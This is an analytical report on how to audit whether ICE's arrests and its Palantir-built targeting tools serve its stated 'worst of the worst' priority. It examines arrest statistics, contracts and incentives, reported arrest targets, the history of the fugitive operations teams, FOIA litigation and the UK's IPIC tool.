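A minimum defined as a number of arrests is easier to meet. Blair and Hausman found that arrests of people with violent convictions were 37% higher in January 2026 than in the second half of 2024, although arrests of people with no conviction had grown far more. ICE would have kept a promise to arrest at least as many violent offenders as before, but it might have broken a promise of equal effort per officer. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that ICE has more than doubled its officers and agents since 2024. With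 twice the staff, 37% more arrests means about a third fewer per officer.

The word "particularly" in the 2025 order best fits a weighted priority, though the order doesn't state the weight. "Worst of the worst" sounds like an exclusive priority or a strict ranking. In much of the public argument, critics test one of these interpretations while officials defend another.

### Who counts as a criminal

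The best-known dispute is over how to define the group. In the FactCheck.org article *As ICE arrests increased, a higher portion had no U.S. criminal record*, Farley analyzed ICE arrests from January 20 to October 15, 2025. About 36.5% of the people arrested had a criminal conviction, 29.8% had pending charges but no conviction, and 33.7% had neither.

Officials and critics can both count the people with pending charges. Officials can add them to the first group and truthfully say that two thirds of those arrested (66.3%) had criminal histories, while critics can add them to the last group and truthfully say that nearly two thirds (63.5%) had no conviction.

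Narrower definitions give much smaller shares. Internal DHS figures obtained by CBS News show the most serious charge or conviction of each person with a record. The New York Times, as cited by Farley, counted only violent convictions.

| Who counts as a priority | Share of ICE arrests | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a conviction or pending charge | 66% | Jan. 20 to Oct. 15, 2025 | Farley |
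| Anyone with a conviction | 36.5% | Jan. 20 to Oct. 15, 2025 | Farley |
| Anyone with a violent charge or conviction | 13.9% | Jan. 21, 2025 to Jan. 31, 2026 | CBS News |
| Anyone with a violent conviction | 7% | Jan. 20 to Oct. 15, 2025 | New York Times, cited by Farley |
| Anyone with a homicide or sexual assault charge or conviction | 1.9% | Jan. 21, 2025 to Jan. 31, 2026 | CBS News |

Even "violent" needs a definition. Of the roughly 54,650 people in the 13.9%, about 43,000 had assault as their most serious offense, which can range from a bar fight to an attempted killing. Without them, the share falls to 3%. ABC News' *Just 3% of recent ICE detainees had a violent felony conviction* (2026) also reported 3%, but it counted only felony convictions, included assault, and looked at people in detention.

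DHS puts the share of arrestees with convictions or pending charges at 70%, not 66%. It told the Washington Examiner that this was about 416,000 of the 595,000 people the administration had arrested by December 11, 2025. The internal document lists only 393,000 ICE arrests through the end of January 2026, and classifies 229,000 of them, or 58%, as arrests of "criminal aliens". If the internal document is right, the 416,000 can't all be ICE arrests, so an auditor should ask which agencies' arrests each count includes.

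Noem went further in a January 2026 television interview quoted by Farley, in which she appeared to say that 70% had charges or convictions for violent crimes. Her own department's figure for ICE arrests was 13.9%.

### The government's case and the replies

The government has a reasonable argument for counting pending charges. ICE doesn't need a conviction to deport someone, and few people would want it to ignore a man awaiting trial for murder. The definition isn't new, either. ICE's 2017 memo covered people facing charges, and CBS News's 72% figure for fiscal 2024, under Biden, also combines charges and convictions.

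Cato replies that many charges are minor and never lead to a conviction, and that an ICE arrest can prevent the person's case from being heard in court. If ICE deports people before trial, their charges may never be resolved, and the data can't show how many were guilty. An auditor could estimate this from the conviction rate for similar charges in earlier years.

Cato also argues that the slogan is still wrong if pending charges are counted along with convictions. Its leaked figures cover people booked into ICE detention from October 1 to mid-November 2025, including those Border Patrol had arrested. Of these, 73% had no conviction, and 47% had neither a conviction nor a pending charge. DHS called Cato's chart "made up". ICE's own arrest records for the first half of October, which came out soon afterwards, showed 71% and 45%.

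Traffic and immigration offenses raise a different problem. Cato found that most of the convicted people in its data had vice, immigration or traffic convictions. About half of those with a criminal history in the internal DHS document fall under "other" crimes, which could include entering the country illegally. If illegal entry puts someone in the priority group, the group includes people whose only crime was the immigration violation. McLaughlin answered that "nonviolent" is misleading too, because it covers drug trafficking, distributing child pornography, drunk driving and human smuggling. Both objections are fair, and an auditor can address both by listing each offense instead of sorting people into "criminal" and "noncriminal".

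DHS has also claimed that everyone it arrests committed a crime by entering the country illegally. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How ICE is arresting soaring numbers of immigrants with no criminal record* (2026) points out that many of them entered legally and overstayed a visa, which is generally a civil violation. And if everyone ICE can deport counts as a criminal, then a priority on criminals doesn't help officers choose among them.

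The government argues more broadly that nobody in the country unlawfully is exempt from enforcement. Section 2 of the order supports this, and Tom Homan, the White House "border czar", warned of collateral arrests before Trump took office. State police also hand over people from traffic stops whom ICE never sought. Arthur, the critic of the 2021 memo, told The Washington Post, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that people without criminal records won't leave voluntarily "unless there is a threat of enforcement". On that view, arresting some of them helps persuade others to leave. These points are a good answer to the charge that ICE broke an exclusive rule. If the priority is a strict ranking, though, ICE would still have to show that it went after the dangerous people first.

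Finally, officials say that many people without a US record are dangerous. ICE cites Antonio Israel Lazo-Quintanilla, whose only US offense was driving without a license but who is wanted in El Salvador for aggravated homicide and extortion. It also cites Akhror Bozorov, who is wanted in Uzbekistan for involvement with a terrorist organization. Almost any definition of "worst of the worst" would include such people, but the public arrest data would count them as noncriminals if they had no US charges.

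Farley replies that DHS has published nothing showing how common these cases are. Graeme Blair of the Deportation Data Project told him that ICE's released data contained no foreign criminal records and called the claim "a lot of bluster". Two examples can't show how common such cases are in a group of well over 100,000 people. ICE could show this by releasing the number of arrested people with a foreign conviction, a foreign warrant or an Interpol notice, counted separately because a warrant is only an accusation. It would also need to say when officers learned of each one, since a warrant they discovered after the arrest can't have been the reason they chose that person.

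## What contracts, arrest targets and payments reward

Even a clearly worded priority competes with the operating metric, which agencies rarely announce. Outsiders can look for the metric in contracts, which the government publishes in part, and in instructions to managers, most of which become public through leaks and lawsuits.

### How to read a contract

The papers behind a federal software purchase come from different officials at different times. Five kinds bear on the operating metric:

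- The statement of work lists what the contractor must do. It often begins with a mission, which binds nobody. In ICE's *Performance Work Statement* (2025), a draft for contractors who develop leads, the mission is to find people who threaten public safety or national security. An auditor should check whether any of the tasks depends on how dangerous a person is.
- The sole-source justification explains why the agency didn't hold a competition. ICE's *Limited-Sources Justification* (2019) for ICM, its older Palantir case system, is one example. Officials write these papers to defend a decision, so they are better evidence of the need ICE claimed than of what it bought.
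- Performance measures define good work, for example as hours without an outage or leads per month.
- Payment terms set out what triggers each payment.
- Modifications change the deal later, and can add work that the original contract never mentioned.

A quick way to test whether a contract rewards particular arrests is to ask whether the contractor would earn a different amount if ICE used the product to arrest only murderers, or only people with clean records. Under the 2014 contract for ICM, which ICE (2019) released with the dollar amounts blacked out, Palantir would have earned the same whoever ICE arrested. It earned 10% of a fixed price for an analysis of gaps, 25% for freezing the code and 50% for integration and testing.

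### The ImmigrationOS award

ICE awarded Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS on April 11, 2025, by modifying the company's existing order for ICM. ICE's public notice, *Investigative Case Management* (2025), singles out affiliates of transnational criminal organizations, "violent criminals, and visa overstays", without ranking them.

The notice gives one dated deliverable, a prototype before September 25, 2025. A prototype could have met that deadline whether it found only visa overstays or only violent criminals. ICE also asks for accurate "metrics of alien departures" and for a process from identification to removal that minimizes time and resources. Neither request depends on how dangerous anyone is, and an office can cut the time it spends per removal by choosing easier cases.

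ICE made a narrower argument for why it couldn't wait for a competition. *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir*, an article on the contracting news site OrangeSlices, reproduces much of the justification, in which ICE says it urgently needs the software to pursue cartels and gangs such as MS-13. ICE says only Palantir could deliver in time, because ICM already combined the necessary data and had security approval. ICE also wanted the tool for finding people who had overstayed a visa. The same software can do both, but an auditor shouldn't treat the passage about gangs as a description of how ICE would use the tool.

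Palantir gave its staff a third version, which focused on the most serious criminals, on an internal page that 404 Media published. The measures it mentioned were "process mining metrics", which track how cases move from step to step. These could help an auditor if they showed, for instance, how long cases involving violent convictions sat untouched. Palantir also listed "enforcement criteria" among the things that might change over the next few years, and said it would keep supporting its teams at ICE. In a July 2025 letter to Amnesty International, quoted by The Washington Post, it said it was "not an oversight authority". The company regards setting priorities as its customer's responsibility.

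The later contract documents add money but no measure of severity. On September 25, 2025, ICE modified the order again, for $29.9 million. According to OrangeSlices' *DHS ICE awards $30M Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) sole source support*, the money paid for licenses, operations and maintenance. The April change was modification 6 and the September one was modification 12, which suggests five more in between. An auditor should request all of them, since any could contain a performance measure.

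Someone searching spending records for "ImmigrationOS" could miss all of this, because Voidly's *PALANTIR TECHNOLOGIES INC* (2026), a copy of the federal spending record, describes the order only as support and enhancements for ICM. The record shows $150.7 million committed by April 2026 for the whole case system, so that figure isn't the price of ImmigrationOS.

That order ended on May 4, 2026, and a new one began the next day. HigherGov (2026), a site that tracks federal contracts, lists the new order at $86.3 million for one year of the removal branch's case management system. The price is fixed, but the listing also marks the order as "performance based", so under federal contracting rules it should have measurable standards. Those standards are the best place to look for a measure tied to the priority.

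Because the contract has no measure of severity, ICE can't use it to hold Palantir to the stated priority, or cite Palantir's success under it as evidence that the priority was met. Paying a software company for working software isn't improper, and paying Palantir extra for each violent offender arrested would create its own problems, such as a reason to label more people violent. ICE and Palantir declined to tell The Washington Post whether ImmigrationOS helped compile the "worst of the worst" lists.

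### Paying by the address or the lead

Other ICE contracts do tie money or duties to volume. In autumn 2025, ICE's *Request for Information* asked companies to comment on a proposal for "skip tracing", which means finding people who have moved or are hard to locate. Each contractor would receive about 10,000 names, with more to follow, and would check each person's address, first with databases and then, if necessary, by watching the home or workplace.

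ICE suggested several kinds of bonus:

- more money for confirming a home or workplace on the first attempt;
- more for fast reports, for example within 48 hours of receiving a case;
- more for finishing at least 90% of the caseload on time, or for exceeding it;
- more for good documentation, few errors and compliance with the law.

None of these depends on what the person did. A contractor would earn as much for finding someone who overstayed a visa as for finding someone convicted of murder, and would probably earn it sooner if the person who overstayed has a lease, which makes them easier to find. The draft definition of "verify" also includes visits that produced "inconclusive information". An auditor would need to know whether ICE counted such visits as successes when it calculated bonuses.

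This request for comments was non-binding, but ICE later signed contracts. HigherGov's *DHS ICE Skip Tracing Services* describes a monthly caseload of about 50,000 addresses per company and a total of about 1.5 million cases. YAC News' *ICE pays bounties to find immigrants as AI tools misidentify people* (2026) reports that 13 companies received contracts worth up to $1.2 billion over two years, with bonuses for finding people within seven or 14 days. HigherGov lists one December 2025 order, to B.I. Incorporated, as ["Fixed Price Incentive"]. An auditor would need the order's incentive formula to know what changes the payment.

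Sharon Bradford Franklin, a former chair of the federal privacy oversight board, compared the contractors to bounty hunters, although they don't arrest anyone and ICE chooses the names. If ICE sent them only people with violent convictions, paying for speed would serve the priority. If the batch is mixed, a deadline bonus gives the company a reason to start with whoever is easiest to find. An auditor should ask what share of each batch belonged to the priority group, and whether the company returned those cases later or less often than the rest.

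ICE had set a quota for leads before. In 2017 it proposed the Extreme Vetting Initiative, a plan to screen visa holders and monitor their social media. In its requirements, ICE told the contractor to generate "a minimum of 10,000 investigative leads annually". At the time, the responsible unit reviewed more than a million possible violations a year and sent about 8,400 cases to field offices. The minimum was about 19% above that number. If only 8,400 people a year warranted investigation, the contractor would have had to include about 1,600 people who did not warrant it to meet the quota.

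ICE may have believed that its existing process missed serious cases, and the minimum of 10,000 leads is only about 1% of the violations under review. ICE also required each lead to be accurate and thorough. But an accurate lead can concern someone harmless, and a contractor working to a minimum gets no credit for concluding that fewer people are worth pursuing. After objections from Congress and others, ICE renamed the project Visa Lifecycle Vetting in 2018, according to an official's email quoted by EFF, and the department awarded a contract worth $101 million. An auditor would first check whether that contract kept the minimum.

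### The goal of 3,000 arrests a day

The best evidence of what managers want from ICE's own officers is a series of reported arrest targets. In January 2025 The Washington Post reported that each field office had to make 75 arrests a day and that managers would be "held accountable" for falling short. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, Stephen Miller, then White House deputy chief of staff, called the figures "a floor, not a ceiling" on CNN.

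In May, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Miller and Noem had demanded 3,000 arrests a day, three times the number earlier in the term. Axios relied on two unnamed sources, but Miller soon confirmed the figure, telling Fox News that the administration was "looking to set" a minimum goal of 3,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Denies 3,000-a-Day Arrest Target as Court Limits ICE*. Homan, the border czar, said that there was no quota but that 3,000 wasn't enough.

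The number then became an issue in a lawsuit over immigration raids in Los Angeles. At a hearing before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Judge Ronald Gould asked what had motivated officers to seize so many people so quickly. The Justice Department answered two days later in *Vasquez Perdomo, et al. v. Noem, et al* (2025), a letter signed by its lawyer Yaakov Roth. Roth wrote that DHS had confirmed that nobody had directed ICE's leaders or field offices to meet any numerical quota or target. He accepted that the quotation about 3,000 might be accurate, but wrote that "no such goal has been set as a matter of policy". He added that enforcement followed individual assessments, resources and priorities, "not volume metrics".

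This denial deserves more weight than a press statement, because a lawyer who knowingly misleads a court risks punishment. It is also consistent with Miller's words on Fox News, since an administration can be looking to set a goal without having set one. It is harder to reconcile with the reported 75 arrests per office and Miller's remark about a floor, neither of which Roth mentioned. Roth was also passing on what the department had told him, which isn't the same as an official testifying under oath.

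The letter also doesn't cover later events. An ICE officer testified in Oregon that his team had been told verbally to make eight arrests a day. In July 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a New York Times report, based partly on internal documents, that ICE's leaders had ordered more officers to make arrests and that daily arrests had roughly doubled from 1,000. *Secret Order to ICE Agents Revealed as Republicans Panic* (Hartley, 2026) describes a CNN report from October that the goal was again 3,000 arrests a day, or 19,000 a week to allow for lower weekend staffing. DHS replied that "there are NO quotas on arrests".

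Part of this dispute is about words. A quota usually implies a penalty for missing it, while a goal may not. For an audit, what matters is whether the number affects careers or pay, and here the evidence is uneven:

- Penalties for managers have the best support. In February 2025 ICE reassigned two senior officials, reportedly because arrests and deportations were rising too slowly. DHS confirmed the moves and said that ICE needed "a culture of accountability".
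- Evidence of payments to officers is weaker. In August 2025 ICE announced cash bonuses for fast deportations in an internal email, then canceled them within hours. DHS said that nobody had authorized the plan.
- The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that ICE rewards individual agents for each arrest, even if the person is later released. It didn't describe the rewards.

To settle the matter, an auditor would need managers' performance reviews, headquarters' weekly reports to field offices, and any emails that compare offices by number of arrests. Headquarters can demand more arrests and still specify whom to look for, as in the "criminal nexus" email for Minnesota, so an order to raise arrests isn't by itself an order to ignore the priority.

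ICE has never come close to the goal of 3,000 arrests a day over a whole year. Its 491,000 arrests in fiscal 2026, a total CBS News confirmed in *ICE deportations and arrests hit record high* (2026), average about 1,345 a day. The goal can still do harm, because a manager far below a target has a reason to welcome any arrest that counts toward it.

### What a count does to a team's week

Suppose a team has 80 officer-hours. A serious case, such as a man who stabbed someone and keeps changing apartments, takes 20 hours. An easy case, such as a cook with a lease and regular shifts, takes two. For simplicity, assume every case ends in an arrest and there are enough cases of either kind to fill the team's hours.

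The table shows some ways to spend the 80 hours. An easy arrest is worth one point, and the last two columns show the total points if a serious arrest is worth 5 or 15.

| Serious arrests | Easy arrests | Total arrests | Points (serious = 5) | Points (serious = 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 30 | 31 | 35 | 45 |
| 2 | 20 | 22 | 30 | 50 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 20 | 60 |

If headquarters counts arrests, the team does best by working 40 easy cases and no serious ones, because a serious case takes as long as ten easy ones. Giving five points for a serious arrest and one for an easy arrest doesn't change this, since a serious arrest would have to be worth more than ten. At 15 points, the best plan is four serious cases and no easy ones.

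Targeting software can make the problem worse even when its leads are accurate. If the team starts the week with only ten easy leads, then even under a plain count of arrests it will arrest those ten people in 20 hours and spend the other 60 on three serious cases, because it has no easy leads left. If a new targeting platform supplies 30 more easy leads, all with correct addresses, the team will make 40 easy arrests and drop the serious cases. Total arrests will rise from 13 to 40, while serious arrests will fall from three to none.

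An auditor who tested only the software would find accurate records and correct addresses. The team changes its behavior because it has both a count target and a larger supply of easy cases. Under the 15-point target, the same team would work four serious cases with or without the new leads.

A weighted target has problems too. Someone has to decide what each kind of case is worth, and officers gain by recording borderline cases as serious. Searches also fail, and 20 hours spent looking for a man who isn't found count for nothing under either target. A manager who has to report every week may prefer the certain two-hour case even when the longer one is worth more points.

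The inspector general's August 2026 report on Homeland Security Investigations measured a similar trade-off. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary, increased immigration enforcement cut the hours spent combating fentanyl trafficking by 30% and fentanyl investigations by 24% between fiscal 2024 and 2025. These declines are better evidence of a shift in effort than the 39% fall in seizures, which could also reflect a change in the amount of fentanyl being smuggled.

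### The fugitive teams

ICE has set a target for the number of arrests before, and that effort is unusually well documented. The National Fugitive Operations Program was set up in 2003 to find "fugitive aliens", mainly people who had stayed after a removal order, and especially dangerous ones. A law clinic at Cardozo School of Law obtained the program's internal memos and arrest figures through a FOIA lawsuit.

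In a January 2004 memo, ICE required at least 75% of its fugitive operations teams' targets to be "criminal aliens". Collateral arrests didn't count toward that share. In a January 2006 memo, the agency dropped the percentage and told teams to prioritize fugitives by five levels, from threats to national security down to people with no criminal record. It also set each team a goal of 1,000 arrests or closed cases a year, up from a quota of 125, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *ICE Fugitive Operations Program Billed as Having Explicit National Security Focus*, a summary of the institute's 2009 study.

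That September, ICE stopped counting cases toward a team's goal of 1,000 if they were closed on paper, for instance because the person had already left the country. It began counting arrests of people who weren't fugitives, if they took place during an operation that headquarters had approved and the field office averaged at least 500 fugitive arrests per team. The five levels stayed in force, but the goal gave no extra credit for the higher ones.

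The figures ICE released show the following, with the last two columns calculated from its totals:

| Fiscal year | Teams | Arrests | Classed as criminal | Criminal arrests per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 17 | 7,959 | 45% | 212 |
| 2006 | 47 | 15,462 | 29% | 96 |
| 2007 | 75 | 30,407 | 18% | 72 |
| 2008 | 99 | 34,149 | 23% | 80 |

The Migration Policy Institute found that 73% of the nearly 97,000 people the teams arrested from 2003 to early 2008 had no criminal record. Michael Wishnie, a Yale law professor and fellow at the institute, called this "mission drift" toward "the easiest targets". The institute also reported that fugitives with convictions fell from 32% of arrests in 2003 to 9% in 2007. Adding the levels for violent convictions and other criminal records in ICE's released figures gives about 16% for 2007. The two counts may define a criminal record differently, but both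 are low for a program meant to pursue dangerous people.

It is harder to show that the 1,000-arrest goal caused the decline. ICE dropped the 75% rule in the same memo that introduced the goal, so their effects can't be separated. The program was also growing fast, and the first 17 teams may have found the easiest criminal fugitives before the others started. Arrests of people who weren't fugitives rose from 27% of the total in fiscal 2005 to 35% in 2006, before ICE let them count toward the goal. They reached 40% in 2007, the first year they counted, then fell to 24% in 2008, though the released set contains no memo later than the one that set the goal.

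Arrests in the top three levels, which cover security threats, threats to the community and violent convictions, more than doubled from 519 in 2005 to 1,150 in 2008, a real gain that ICE could also have cited. But the number of teams grew almost sixfold, so the average fell from about 31 such arrests per team a year to about 12.

The teams never came near the goal. They averaged roughly 400 arrests each in 2007, so another easy arrest still helped them toward it. A team that couldn't find any dangerous fugitives had every reason to spend its time arresting whoever was easiest to arrest. The institute recommended replacing the goal with a system that put dangerous fugitives ahead of all other arrests, and moving staff elsewhere when a team couldn't find any.

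## Getting the records: information requests, lawsuits and leaks

The memos behind the fugitive teams' 1,000-arrest goal became public only because a law clinic sued ICE for them. Anyone who wants the equivalent records for ELITE, or for ICE's current arrest goals, will probably have to sue or hope for a leak. By July 2026, ICE had also stopped publishing its regular detention and deportation statistics, according to WLRN's *Amid increased scrutiny, ICE detention and deportation data goes dark* (2026). Congress had required those statistics in an appropriations bill, but there is some debate about whether the requirement still applies because ICE now gets much of its money through a different budget process.

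### From request to lawsuit

A FOIA request is a letter that describes records well enough for the agency's staff to find them. The requester doesn't have to give a reason. A good model is Blair, Hausman and Mukherjee's *FOIA Request For Individual-Level PERSIST Data* (2025), which the three professors sent to DHS through a lawyer. PERSIST is a dataset that follows immigration cases from beginning to end. They asked for:

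- a spreadsheet with a row for each person or case, plus any existing notes needed to understand it;
- an anonymous ID number for each person, so that they could join rows from different tables without learning anyone's name;
- faster processing, because the public urgently needed the information (the agency has ten days to rule on this);
- a waiver of fees, because they would publish the data for free;
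- the reasons for any refusal, and every part of a record that the agency had no right to withhold.

The agency has 20 working days to say whether it will comply, and can generally take ten more in unusual circumstances. If it refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency, which has another 20 working days to decide. If the agency misses its original deadline, the requester can skip the appeal and sue in federal court.

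Many people who request records end up suing for them. In March 2026, the watchdog group American Oversight sent ICE seven records requests about unpaid medical claims for detainees. It sued in August, saying ICE hadn't responded (American Oversight, 2026).

Agencies may release records slowly even after being sued. EPIC, a privacy group, asked for records on ICE's Palantir databases in August 2017 and sued that December. ICE released documents in ten batches, and the case ended in January 2020. At that pace, an auditor asking about ELITE could receive records describing a version that officers no longer use.

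### What ICE may withhold, and how a court checks

FOIA has nine exemptions. The ones most likely to come up in a request about targeting software are these:

- Exemption 7(E) covers law enforcement techniques and procedures. It also covers guidelines, if releasing them carries a reasonable risk of helping people get around the law. ICE would probably use it for much of ELITE.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information. It could protect the code behind the address score, which Palantir may regard as its own. It is harder to apply to a setting that ICE's staff chose, such as which filters are on by default.
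- Exemption 5 covers internal advice and debate before a decision. An email arguing that convictions should count for more would qualify, but the rule that ICE then adopted generally wouldn't.
- Exemptions 6 and 7(C) protect personal privacy. They justify removing names and addresses. They are a weaker reason to withhold anonymous rows, although a rare nationality and a small town could together identify someone.

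Even when an exemption applies, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the protected part and mark how much it removed and why. In court, the agency has to justify its refusals, usually with a sworn statement from an official. The judge can also read the disputed material in private.

A lawsuit over the Enforcement Integrated Database, ICE's main arrest database, shows how demanding this test is. Susan Long and David Burnham, who founded the research organization TRAC, sued in 2014 for the names of the database's tables and fields, the meaning of its codes, and the diagrams of how its tables connect. Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on what remained of the case in *Long v. ICE* (2025).

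Under Exemption 7(E), ICE only had to show logically how a release might create a risk, which Mehta called a "relatively low bar". ICE met that standard for the diagrams, because a hacker could use them as a "thieves' map". It also met the standard for the definitions of fields that link tables and for details of connections to other agencies' active databases.

ICE failed to justify withholding much of the rest. It had withheld plain-English names for the linking fields, although one of its officials had testified that it regularly released plain-English names to reduce the risk. The official later said this didn't apply to linking fields, but didn't explain why. ICE also appeared to have blacked out the letters "INS", which stand for an agency that no longer exists. Mehta ordered ICE to release such material, noting that it had failed for a fourth time to justify some of its redactions.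 ICE could have shown the judge sensitive evidence in private but chose not to.

For ELITE, this suggests that ICE can withhold a good deal if it explains the danger of releasing each item, but much less with one general warning for everything. But Long and Burnham waited almost 12 years for this ruling, and databases change. Long and TRAC had to sue again for an up-to-date list of tables, fields and codes, a case described on Public Citizen's *Long v. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (2022)* page.

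### What to ask for

A request for "all records about ELITE" invites years of argument over emails. An auditor of priorities can ask for a shorter list:

- The data dictionary, which lists the tables and fields and explains them. It would show whether ICE even records what a priority depends on, such as the type of conviction or the reason for dropping a lead. It would also supply the exact field names to use in later requests.
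- Filter defaults and the default sort order, which would show whether officers see priority cases or easy-to-find people first unless they change the settings.
- The scoring rules and a dated history of changes to them. The rules would show whether anything besides the source and age of an address affects the score. The dates would let an auditor compare arrests before and after each change.
- Override rates, meaning how often officers or supervisors depart from what the software recommends.
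- Query logs, which would show what officers searched for and whether they chose people or an area first.
- Training slides. A lesson that begins by drawing a shape around an apartment complex teaches a different habit from one that begins with a list of people convicted of violence.
- Anonymized rows for people whom officers considered but didn't pursue, with the date, type of conviction, range of address score and what happened to the lead.

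Override rates are most useful when broken down by group. Suppose supervisors review 200 leads and reject 20, an override rate of 10%. If they reject 12 of the 40 leads on people with violent convictions and 8 of the other 160, the rates for the two groups are 30% and 5%. The office would be dropping the people it says it wants most at six times the rate of everyone else. The auditor would also need the recorded reasons, because the office might be avoiding slow cases or the addresses for those 12 leads might have been bad.

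An address score in ELITE isn't a recommendation to arrest anyone, so a requester would have to define what counts as an override, such as officers skipping an address that scored higher than the one they visited.

The wording of a request also matters because FOIA covers only existing records. An agency that has never calculated an override rate can decline to do so, so it is safer to ask for the log entries and calculate the rate from them. Records held only by a contractor can also be unavailable, so a requester should ask for any specification or test report that Palantir gave ICE, as well as for the formula itself.

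If an auditor can fight for only one item, it should probably be the rows for people the agency did not pursue. Without them, the auditor has little to compare the arrests with, and ICE has already shown that it can release data in that form.

### How the Deportation Data Project gets arrest records

The person-level arrest data in wide use since early 2025 came from lawsuits. By April 2026, the Deportation Data Project (2026) had won six releases by suing ICE. *Immigration Enforcement in the First Nine Months of the Second Trump Administration* (Blair and Hausman, 2026) uses a release that runs to October 15, 2025, which came from a suit over a request by UCLA's Center for Immigration Law and Policy. Mukherjee, a law professor at Columbia, brought the suit that produced the later release, which runs to March 2026.

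The data is useful partly because of an earlier case. ICE's databases identify each person by Alien Number, which is private. When ICE removed the number from records it gave the American Civil Liberties Union, nobody outside the agency could tell which arrest belonged with which detention. In 2023 a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, ordered ICE to replace the number with a meaningless ID. The American Immigration Council's *Resounding Victory in a Data Case Against ICE* explains that the substitution doesn't create a new record. The court also held that running a query to extract data the agency already has doesn't create one. Its rulings bind federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, which gives some requesters a reason to sue there.

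Blair and Hausman use these IDs to join the tables. They link an arrest to a detention if the arrest took place up to ten days before the person's recorded booking, or less than five days after it, because some dates may be approximate. They leave out arrest records without an ID.

ICE controls what each data release contains. In the data running to March 2026, it blacked out the reasons some people were released from detention and renamed several fields, according to the Deportation Data Project's *ICE data release*. TRAC's founders had the same problem years earlier in another of their cases. According to the Justice Department's summary, *Long v. ICE* (2018), ICE was withholding "disappearing fields" that it had previously released. The judge wasn't persuaded by ICE's argument that the earlier releases had been voluntary, but ruled for neither side. Anyone auditing ICE should keep every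 old data release and compare the lists of fields.

The releases also have no timetable. Each update generally takes another lawsuit, according to Big Local News' *The Deportation Data Project*, and the latest data can be months old when an argument starts. In April 2026 Hausman sued for five spreadsheets covering every encounter, detainer request, arrest, detention and removal, and asked the court to order ICE to keep producing them. Such an order would help an audit more than another single release, because the auditor could check a new priority while it was still in force.

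A month earlier, TRAC (2026) had won a ruling for a larger set of linked records, along with the tables needed to read the codes. Judge David Hurd rejected ICE's argument that the work would be too burdensome, finding that the agency routinely copied such data, and warned against "a war of attrition". The suit had taken more than two years, and the ruling only started talks on when ICE would hand over the records.

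### The suit over ELITE and ImmigrationOS

Arrest records show whom ICE arrested but not what its officers saw on the screen. Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, is trying to get closer to the software. It sued ICE and DHS in June 2026 after filing a FOIA request. According to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*, it wants, among other things:

- unredacted communications between ICE and Palantir about systems including ImmigrationOS;
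- communications with DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, which WIRED reported was working on a "master database" of immigrants;
- agreements between ICE, DOGE and other agencies;
- specific Palantir contracts;
- training material on ImmigrationOS, and ICE's own presentations about the systems.

No ruling or release of records in the case appeared to be public by early December 2026. American Oversight filed a related suit in April against ICE, DHS and three other agencies over their use of Palantir systems. The group's case page lists that suit as open.

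The training material and presentations are the most promising part of the Just Futures Law request for an audit of priorities, because they could show what ICE tells officers to look for. The contracts might contain the missing performance standards. The communications will probably be the hardest to get in full, since ICE can argue that they contain Palantir's business secrets and internal debate. Even if ICE released everything requested, the records might not show how officers use the tools, because 404 Media's summary mentions no query logs, override rates or records of rejected leads.

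### The UK's IPIC tool

The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) that recommends which case officials should consider next. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year requesting information about it. Requesters in the UK can complain to a regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), without first going to court.

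In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office says that IPIC applies rules to include or exclude records, then returns the results in order of priority. It says that managers can narrow the results to suit their own priorities, and that the tool isn't trained on data. Privacy International calls IPIC AI, but as the Home Office describes it, the tool is a set of ordinary rules.

An official either accepts a recommendation, which means they consider the action appropriate, or rejects it. Staff must still enter an accepted action in the main casework system before it happens. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that these differences push busy officials toward accepting. The Home Office says it encourages staff to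 reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for either choice.

A low rejection rate could therefore mean that the recommendations are good or that officials are avoiding the extra work of explaining a rejection. The written explanations would help an auditor study the rejections, but acceptances would have no similar record. To separate the two possibilities, an auditor could have officials decide a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendations and check how often they choose the same action.

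Privacy International learned about the accept and reject steps from redacted documents. The files attached to its *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) include a data protection assessment, manuals for managers and caseworkers, and a training guide. With equivalent documents for ELITE, auditors could answer several questions about its defaults, even if the sensitive parts were removed.

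The ICO notice concerns a request made in October 2023. It doesn't name the requester, but the dates fit Privacy International's account. The Home Office at first refused to release any training material. It released redacted user guides only in October 2024, after the ICO had formally demanded a response. The next month, the ICO upheld the remaining redactions.

### Would disclosure help people evade arrest?

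The Home Office argued for secrecy in more detail than ICE usually does. It said people who knew how it ranks cases could take steps to make their own cases "extremely low priority". It also said the documents could reveal types of cases it planned to pursue but hadn't announced. The requester replied that people couldn't manipulate a tool just by knowing what it recommends, because they would also need to know how much each factor counts and be able to change those factors. The ICO sided with the Home Office, applying the test of whether disclosure "would be likely" to harm immigration control.

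American courts have accepted similar arguments. In *BuzzFeed Inc. v. DHS* (2022), a case about border and immigration records, the judge agreed that diagrams of the arrest database would help hackers, according to the Justice Department's summary.

The argument is reasonable, but it applies more strongly to some records than others. A man who learns that ICE looks for people with convictions can't remove his manslaughter conviction, but if he learns that recent clinic records raise his score, he can stop giving his address to a clinic. The requester's reply to the Home Office suggests asking whether each item tells people something new that they could act on.

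| Record | Where the evasion argument is strong | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Data dictionary | Fields that link tables or active databases | Ordinary field names and their meanings |
| Filter defaults | Defaults that reveal a current operation | Whether the criminality filter is on |
| Scoring rules | Exact weights for each source of addresses | Whether the score includes danger at all |
| Change history | Entries that reveal current weights | Dates and general reasons for changes |
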